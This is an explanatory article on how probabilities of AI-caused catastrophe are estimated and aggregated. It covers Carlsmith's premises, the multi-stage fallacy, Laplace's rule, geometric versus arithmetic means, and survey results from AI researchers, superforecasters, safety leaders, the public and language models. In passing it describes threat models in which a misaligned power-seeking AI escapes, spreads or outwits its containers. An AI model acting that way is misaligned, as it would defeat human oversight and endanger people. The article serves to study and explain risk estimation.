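Soares calls this error the multi-stage fallacy. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Whatever the argument is about, multiplying n such steps gives a total near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. His example is the American forecaster Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and gave him very little chance of passing them all.

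The fallacy distorts an estimate most when the steps share a cause. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, each with a 50% chance when considered alone. Multiplying these gives 12.5%. Now suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful, and each step has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all three is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%.

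The multiplication went wrong because it used 50% three times. If the first step happens, the world is probably a careless one, so the second step becomes 82% likely, and if both happen, the third becomes 89% likely. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% again gives 36.5%. Carlsmith's method is sound in principle because it asks for conditional probabilities, but these are hard to give honestly. A forecaster has to imagine that two surprising things have already happened and work out what else must be true of such a world before giving a third a probability as high as 89%.

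A chain also misses any catastrophe that happens in some other way. Someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a misaligned one might escape without anyone choosing to release it. Carlsmith accepts that this makes his product a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two. He does not count cases in which people deliberately use AI to do terrible things.

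Soares then applies the same method to survival. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it gets at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival is then 22.5%, and the chance of doom is 77.5%. Soares uses these numbers, which aren't his own estimates, to show that an outcome looks unlikely when it is made to depend on a chain of conditions, as catastrophe was in Carlsmith's calculation.

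Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three, since a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem. He added that some claims really are chains of conditions, and that multiplying is correct for those. An example is the tiny chance that lightning will strike you next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The skill is to split an argument where it naturally divides and to make any shared cause a separate premise. That seems right, but it depends heavily on the judgement of whoever splits the argument. Writing out one chain for catastrophe and another for survival is at least a useful check. If the first gives a 2% chance of catastrophe and the second a 22% chance of survival, at least one must be badly wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

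Using too few steps carries the opposite danger. In an experiment published in 1983, Kahneman and Tversky asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year, and another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and relations then to break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a break could come about. A vivid story about AI may have the same effect, because a listener who gives one number for "AI takes over" may never ask whether each event in the story is likely.

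Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, shows how many assumptions such a story can contain. She lays out the usual argument step by step to look for holes in it, starting with the claim that any superhuman AI system is likely to be "goal-directed". Supporters say that such systems will be economically valuable and that training may produce them by accident. Carlsmith splits this claim between his first two premises, and much of his 20% doubt about the second comes from the possibility that collections of narrow tools will do the work instead. Someone who starts by imagining a scheming machine has already assumed that this won't happen.

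### Starting from past cases

Carlsmith has another doubt, which isn't about any single premise. His whole scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He is using a reference class, a set of similar past cases in which the frequency of an outcome serves as the starting estimate for a new case. An insurer does the same when it prices a new driver's policy from the accident records of other drivers of the same age.

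One simple way to turn past cases into a probability is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If something happened in k out of n cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula assumes that every possible frequency was equally plausible before we saw any cases. It never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so it satisfies Cromwell's rule. The estimates below all use it. The ape and human species are real, but the round numbers of technologies and predictions are illustrations.

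| Past cases | What happened | Starting estimate for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Four other kinds of human that shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*, such as the Neanderthals | All four died out | 83% chance of extinction |
| The seven living species of great ape, apart from humans | None has died out | 11% chance of extinction |
| The same seven species | People decide the fate of all seven | 89% chance of disempowerment |
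| A hundred major technologies | None wiped out humanity | 1% chance of extinction |
| A thousand predictions that the world was about to end | None came true | 0.1% chance of extinction |

The choice of reference class sets the starting probability and almost entirely determines the final estimate. To reach 10%, a person who starts at 0.1% needs evidence about 111 times more likely if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it won't, while a person who starts at 83% needs evidence about 45 times more likely if it won't. They could read the same research for years and still have very different estimates.

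People who favour the animal cases argue that chimpanzees depend on human goodwill because humans are more intelligent, so humans should think hard before building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but raises two objections. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. The first row of the table is also uncertain, because nobody is sure how far our ancestors were to blame for the Neanderthals' disappearance.

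His second objection is a reason to treat AI as one more technology, but that class also lacks a close match for AI. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI might also try to spread and might outwit the people trying to contain it. AI could be a clever rival that people designed. The animal cases include clever rivals, but nobody designed them, and none of the technologies was a rival.

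Some past cases bear on only a single step, not the whole question. Carlsmith looks at technologies that people held back from despite having reasons to go further. Accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and ethical objections have kept scientists from cloning humans. He thinks that in 1950 he would have expected far more nuclear weapons, in far more hands, than the world had by 2021, and he cites dire predictions about them that proved false. These cases suggest that people can correct course after a fright, which is a reason to lower the probabilities of premises 4 and 5, but they aren't evidence about whether alignment is hard.

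### Simulating uncertain inputs

When Carlsmith multiplies 65% by 80%, he treats each figure as exact. A health economist who posts online as Froolow thought this hid important uncertainty. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Froolow asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their own probabilities. Of these, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that someone builds AGI and dropped the 2070 deadline. A new question separated rogue AI from AI that somebody deliberately orders to do harm.

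The average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%. When Froolow asked for the probability directly, the average was a similar 23.2%. The simulation then went as follows:

1. Pick one person's answer to each question at random. The answer on alignment might come from one respondent and the answer on disempowerment from another.
2. Multiply the six answers to get one possible value for the risk.
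3. Do this 5,000 times.
4. Summarise the 5,000 results.

About half of the results were below 3%, and the average that Froolow chose was 1.6%. Results this low are common because the answers are multiplied together, so a single very low answer makes the product tiny. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% to the last question leaves the total at 1.3%.

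The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens. Researchers used to multiply their best guesses for factors such as the share of planets on which life begins, and concluded that our galaxy should be full of civilisations. Sandberg and his colleagues pointed out that some of these factors might be many orders of magnitude smaller than the best guess. Once they allowed for that, it was no longer surprising that we see no aliens.

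Critics of Froolow's essay accepted that the results were lopsided but objected to the 1.6%. If answers to different questions are drawn independently, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages, so mixing people's answers cannot by itself lower the average risk. The ordinary average of the 5,000 results is 9.65%, close to the 9.74% found by multiplying the ordinary averages of the survey answers. The difference probably comes from missing answers.

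The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from Froolow's use of the geometric mean of the odds instead of an ordinary average. This raised the averages for the individual questions, where most answers were high, and lowered the average of the products, most of which were small. With ordinary averages throughout, the before and after figures are nearly the same.

The simulation's results also conflict with 1.6% as a probability of catastrophe. The risk is 50% or more in about 5% of them. If the share of results at each risk level is the chance that we live in a world with that risk, the most dangerous worlds alone add at least 0.05 × 0.50, or 2.5%, to the overall probability.

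Froolow replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread. In a neighbourhood where a bad electrician wired some of the houses, a house he wired might have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other house a 1% chance. The average of the two is a poor guide for an owner, who should rewire a dangerous house but can relax in a safe one. The owner first needs to find out who did the wiring. On this view, researchers should likewise try to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

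This advice is good if someone can find out how large the risk is. But the survey measured how much 42 people disagreed, which isn't the same as a range of worlds with fixed risks. Two people might give 10% and 90% for the difficulty of alignment because they guess differently about how hard companies will work on it, and companies can still change how hard they work.

The 1.6% is fragile for other reasons too. When a reader asked about outliers, Froolow removed the lowest tenth of the answers, and the figure rose to about 7%. Froolow also concedes that the method breaks down if the inputs are correlated, as Soares thinks they are, and that the analysis relies on Carlsmith's chain as its only model of how a catastrophe could happen.

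### Averaging forecasts that disagree

Anyone who combines several people's estimates has to choose which kind of average to use. Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is about 25%.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds starts with converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). Probabilities of 0.1% and 50% become odds of 1/999 and 1. The square root of their product is about 0.032. Dividing that by one plus itself converts it back into a probability, 0.032 / 1.032, or about 3%. The arithmetic mean of the same two probabilities is about 25%, roughly eight times as high.

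| Two forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.0001% and 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 80% and 99% | 89.5% | 95.2% |

The last row, an example from *aggregating forecasts*, a contribution to a LessWrong discussion, shows that the geometric mean of odds gives more weight to whichever forecaster is closer to certainty, who is not always the optimist. Using odds rather than raw probabilities ensures that the combined chances of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the raw probabilities 0.1% and 50% is 2.2%, and for the corresponding chances of *no* catastrophe, 99.9% and 50%, it is 70.7%, which gives a total of only 73%.

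In two large tests on past forecasts, the geometric mean of odds did better than both the arithmetic mean and the median. It also gives the same result whether Bayes' rule is applied before or after the forecasts are combined. Suppose new evidence arrives that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The two forecasters move from 0.1% and 50% to about 1% and 91%, and the geometric mean of their new odds corresponds to 24%. Updating the old combined forecast of 3% also gives 24%. With the arithmetic mean, updating before combining gives 46%, while updating the old average of 25% gives 77%.

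Defenders of the arithmetic mean answer this by imagining a different situation. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, another post in the debate, gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%, when you know nothing about the subject and cannot tell which of them to trust. If you think one of them is simply right, and each is equally likely to be the one, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean, 5.5%. When evidence comes in, you also shift your trust towards whichever expert thought that evidence more likely. In the previous example, that shift takes the average from 46% to exactly 77%, which removes the inconsistency.

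The method used to average forecasts can greatly change the result. For example, one engineer might say a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing under your car, while another says one in a million. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a 0.1% chance, which some people might risk to save an hour. But if you have no idea which engineer is competent, the chance of collapse is about one in four, which is the arithmetic mean of their probabilities.

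The right way to combine a forecast of 0.1% with one of 50% depends on why they differ. If they come from rival theories of how advanced AI will behave, and each theory has an even chance of being right, the combined probability is their average, about 25%. If they come from two people who weighed overlapping evidence and made different errors, there is a better case for the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3%. That case weakens when the lower forecast is careless, because each extra zero after the decimal point lowers the geometric mean further. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the result zero, however many other forecasters disagree. Surveys of AI researchers usually avoid this problem by reporting the median, or middle answer, which stays the same whether the lowest answer is 0.1% or one in a billion.

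## What probabilities do researchers, forecasters and the public give?

In the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Superforecasters have put the chance that AI causes extinction this century at about 0.4%, while a gathering of AI safety leaders put extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25%. Some of this gap reflects real disagreement, but the groups also answered different questions, and each contains an unusual selection of people.

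| Who answered | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 (1,321 people) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (1,580 in the whole survey) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 18.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
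| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% | – |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.4% | – |
| Experts from several fields, spring 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 5% | – |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 (59 people) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
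| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| American adults, October 2025 (1,770 people) | AI destroys humanity | No number: 53% said "somewhat" or "very" likely | – |
| Language models, November 2026 (241 models) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 10.2% |

### AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its general question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, so a catastrophe in the year 2500 would count.

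In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, and 1,321 of them answered this question (the others received slightly different versions). Their median answer was 5%, and their mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some people gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

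AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%.

The doubling of the median overstates how much researchers' views changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few of them change their minds. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of researchers in 2024 gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, suggests a small rise in concern. A reader who doesn't know which of these researchers to trust is in much the same position as the driver with the two engineers, and has reason to start from the mean of about 18%.

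Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in December 2024, a quarter of researchers put the chance of AI doom at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. About three-quarters gave at least 1%, which would be alarming for almost any other technology, so Hanania goes too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything.

About a quarter of researchers in the 2022 survey put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, at exactly 0%. That answer violates Cromwell's rule, though many of them probably meant a chance too small to be worth writing down.

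In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* thought that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

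*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives a fuller breakdown from a separate survey in 2019. The median respondent gave these probabilities for the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence:

- **Extremely good**, such as rapid growth in human flourishing: 20%
- **Good on balance:** 27%
- **More or less neutral:** 16%
- **Bad on balance:** 10%
- **Extremely bad**, such as human extinction: 2%

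These add up to only 75% because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers. The 2% is lower than the 5% that AI Impacts found in both 2016 and 2023 when it asked about extremely bad outcomes. The 2019 team surveyed different people and worded its question a little differently, so the three figures don't show that worry fell and then rose.

### Who answers the researcher surveys?

AI Impacts sends its survey to everyone it can reach who has recently published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. This probably leaves out many people at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less. Publishing AI research also doesn't give people practice at forecasting AI's effects on society.

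In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. In 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (about 10%), of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results could be badly wrong if worried researchers were more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions against this. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not its risks, and AI Impacts paid respondents. About 95% of those who answered a first question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have quit because they saw the word "extinction".

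Researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% in 2023. Their answers are the best evidence on whether self-selection skewed the results, because they had no strong reason to seek out a survey on the subject. Only about a tenth of respondents called the subject a particular interest, which limits how many can have been AI safety specialists.

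People might also refuse to answer because they find the subject silly. Based on a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts estimated that opinions of some kind might explain about 10% of refusals, though it thinks the true share is probably lower. A 10% share would have been 8.5% of everyone invited in 2023. If all of these people would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who took part, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which was still 5%.

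The 2024 median is less secure. The same adjustment would cut the share of researchers who gave at least 10% from 51% to about 46%, which would push the median below 10%. "At least 5%" is therefore a safer summary of what researchers think than "10%".

AI Impacts also compared who answered in 2023 with who didn't. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Their lower response rate can't have changed the results much, because they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, and those who did gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment, so a sample with more of them might have been slightly more worried.

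Some critics distrust the survey for other reasons. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed the questions and to its links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts replies that it can easily find money for this work, so it has little reason to bend the results to please a funder. It considers the forecasts rough estimates, useful mainly for disproving the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

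A researcher can also give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about other things. Portfolio reports that when another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% considered it a substantial or extreme concern that AI would make false information easier to spread, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

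After Coxon's resignation, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected AI to have a fairly or very good long-term effect on humanity, and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. The 9.7% is the share of researchers who expected that outcome, not the average probability they gave it. With so few respondents, it could be about six points too high or too low by chance alone.

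### Superforecasters and other experts

Very few AI researchers have a record of scored forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has compared subject experts with people who do have such a record. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

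The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and a 2.1% chance that it would cause a catastrophe. The AI experts gave 3% and 12%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which cites *The Economist*. The two groups' estimates still differed after months of argument.

Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction. Their median probabilities of a catastrophe differed about sixfold. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that superforecasters gave a catastrophe roughly an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and AI experts about 25%. This is only a rough guide, since it combines group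 medians.

Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. For all causes together, they put the chance of catastrophe at 9% and of extinction at 1%, while experts put them at 20% and 6%, according to Longterm Wiki.

The medians also don't show how widely the tournament's participants disagreed. Seven gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. Among the rest, superforecasters and experts together, the middle 90% of estimates ran from less than one in 100,000 to 37%.

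Neither group is an obvious authority. Superforecasters earned the title on short-term questions, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about the end of a century. Experts who volunteer for four months of work on human extinction probably take the risk more seriously than their colleagues do. The tournament took place before the release of GPT-4, so its results are weak evidence of how either group would react to the AI systems of 2026.

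The institute has newer figures from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as monthly surveys that track what experts and the general public believe about AI's future. Superforecasters also take part. The experts in one 2025 round were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, whereas everyone in AI Impacts' sample publishes AI research.

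The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that in 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe on much the same scale as in the tournament. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of an article by that news agency, gives the 2026 medians.

| Chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity or more | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
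|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts from several fields, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The experts' figure for 2100 fell from 12% to 5%. The later group includes many economists and policy researchers, who may always have been less worried, so the drop doesn't mean that AI experts have become calmer.

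The superforecasters make a better comparison, although the two groups may not contain the same people. Their long-term estimates hardly changed, but their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. Only about half as much time remained before 2030, so the implied risk per year rose about twentyfold. Very small probabilities are hard to judge, and the rise may partly reflect an arbitrary choice between small numbers, but it gives little reason for reassurance.

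Forecasters named several ways AI could kill so many people, including engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation triggered by AI, and a rogue AI. Some of the less worried participants thought human decisions would be responsible, with AI in a supporting role. When the institute told participants to assume rapid progress in AI, their probabilities roughly doubled. The 5% and 2.4% are therefore averages over faster and slower futures, and don't represent the panel's view of a future with rapid progress.

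In April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters on the same panel predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In a later round, forecasters said rapid progress could bring benefits including more than a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

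Other experts have given much higher probabilities for "catastrophic" outcomes by defining them more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, the 272 participants judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. In this study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. Someone could agree with these estimates and still put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%.

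### People who work on AI safety

The highest expert figures come from people who have chosen to work on the problem. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. They asked how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

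Some of these people think extinction itself is much less likely. One put it below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if humans as they exist today were gone but human preferences still had a major influence on the future. A third, who expects superintelligence, did not see how people could keep control of anything so much more capable than themselves.

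The survey does not show what most people who understand AI think. Few people would make a career of preventing a disaster they considered impossible, so sceptics rarely become leaders in AI safety. The organisers acknowledged this bias and noted that they had published only the answers of people who consented.

One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Others said particular groups were missing, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development. Many of these campaigners are more worried than the average guest, so a broader guest list would not necessarily have produced a lower estimate.

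Self-selection can be even stronger in an audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which used almost the same question as AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. People who attend an evening event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried about it already. The survey also differed from the 2023 survey of researchers in that it took place more than two years later and added a condition that AI development would continue unimpeded.

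### The general public

Pollsters usually ask the public to choose a phrase such as "somewhat likely" instead of giving a numerical probability. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said it was "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control.

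Like the 9.7% in the Cybernews survey, the 53% is a share of people, and the probabilities they had in mind are unknown. The poll shows that the fear is common, but not whether the public is more worried than AI researchers. Half of the researchers in 2024 gave a chance of 10% or more, but they didn't have to call it "likely".

The sample was large, and YouGov weighted it to represent American adults, so it avoids the worst problem of the Harvard survey, though it leaves out everyone outside the United States. The answers also do not show how much thought people had given to the question. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone can find a chatbot helpful and still fear what later systems might do, but a person who truly believed AI would destroy humanity would presumably do more about it than most people do.

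The public appears more pessimistic than experts when asked about AI's overall effect. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, according to Portfolio. In 2026, LEAP asked about the same country and period and found 57.5% among experts and 42% among the public.

The expert figures nearly match, but the public figures are 25 points apart. Opinion could have changed in a year, though there is little other evidence that it did. The pollsters may have offered different answer choices. Polls of the public can also have a selection problem, since people who regularly answer long surveys about AI may like it more than other people do.

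### Language models

In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access, and averaged the answers. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Researchers' answers to the same question in 2023 had varied five times as much.

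Kauk also had the models choose the most likely cause from a list of four. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of the answers and competition between developers for 10%. The models hardly ever chose malicious use or failures within organisations.

Kauk does not treat the models' answers as independent judgements, so their close agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 human experts. Developers train models on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys of AI researchers and arguments about them. They then adjust the models to answer in ways that people find acceptable, which may discourage extreme numbers. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them.

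A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The 241 models count as 241 independent answers if the correlation ρ is 0, but as only about two if ρ is 0.5. Nobody knows the true correlation, but a small one would be surprising.

The models' median of 10% equals the researchers' median from December 2024. That result is probably not the source of the models' answers, because AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, and developers had released half of the models by early March. More likely, the models answered 10% because it is a popular round number in writing about AI risk and falls between the 5% median and 16% mean of the 2023 survey.

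Two of the findings are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. When models reasoned for longer, their best estimate barely changed, but the top of their uncertainty range rose.

Kauk raises the possibility that capable models are beginning to understand what they can do, but says that his results do not show this. Larger models may instead have absorbed more of the literature on AI safety, whose writers tend to give high estimates. Newer models' estimates were also closer together than those of older models, but no higher, as one would expect if developers were using increasingly similar data and methods.

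He worries that people who ask chatbots about the risk will wrongly conclude that humans agree about it. He suggests training a model without the published estimates and then asking it the question again, to see whether models add anything to those estimates.

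## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

When AI Impacts varied the wording of its extinction question, researchers' average answer moved by a few percentage points. The answer format can matter far more. In one experiment, members of the public put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 2% when they answered in percentages, and at 1 in 30 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events.

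### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2023 AI Impacts asked each researcher about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, using one of three versions of the question chosen at random. About half got the general version, which asked about "future AI advances" and had no deadline. About a quarter got a version in which the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the rest got the general version with a limit of 100 years.

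The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the other columns come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The last row covers a separate question that all respondents received.

| Version | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
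| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The answers to the control version are too high compared with those to the general version. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction, so the control version covers only some of the general version's cases. It therefore can't be more probable, just as rain tomorrow afternoon can't be more likely than rain tomorrow. No individual researcher broke this rule, because each saw only one version, but random assignment should have made the groups' views nearly the same.

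As with the rise between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the doubling of the median exaggerates the difference. The share of people who gave at least 10% was only four percentage points higher for the control version, and a gap that size between groups this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the 2022 survey, which had far fewer respondents, produced the same two medians, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation.

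A likely cause is that a named danger is easier to imagine. "Inability to control" AI suggests a story more readily than "future AI advances", which could mean almost anything. Kahneman and Tversky's forecasters made the same mistake about a possible invasion of Poland. In another experiment, people offered to pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause.

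The version that mentions loss of control is also ambiguous. Some researchers may have assumed that control would be lost and estimated how likely extinction would then be. That conditional probability can be higher than the answer to the general question without contradiction. AI Impacts did not test either explanation.

The 100-year limit lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Taken literally, this puts almost nine-tenths of the risk in the next century. Many researchers may believe that, since they expect powerful AI within decades, but people also tend to neglect deadlines. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe ordinary forecasters who gave the Syrian government a 40% chance of falling within three months and others who gave it a 41% chance of falling within six. Superforecasters gave it a 15% chance for three months and 24% for six.

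Wording had a much larger effect on the survey's questions about timing. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. AI Impacts doesn't know why the dates differ, but one possible reason is that it asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, just before it asked about all occupations.

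### When the answers must add up to 100%

For the "extremely bad" question, researchers had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity, assuming that it will exist. The mean answers were 23% for extremely good, 29% for good on balance, 21% for neutral, 18% for bad on balance and 9% for extremely bad (the example given was human extinction).

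The mean answer to this question was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general one. This question should have drawn the higher answers, because it assumes that the technology arrives, and "extremely bad" seems to include extinction and other outcomes. Every researcher received this question and one of the extinction questions, so the gap can't come from a difference between two groups of people.

The format is a better explanation. Some people say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea, and a single empty box does nothing to discourage this. When the question has them divide 100% among five outcomes, someone who gives 50% to "extremely bad" has only 50% left for the other four, and may notice that they don't believe this. The two questions have the same median, which fits this explanation because a few very high answers can raise a mean without moving a median.

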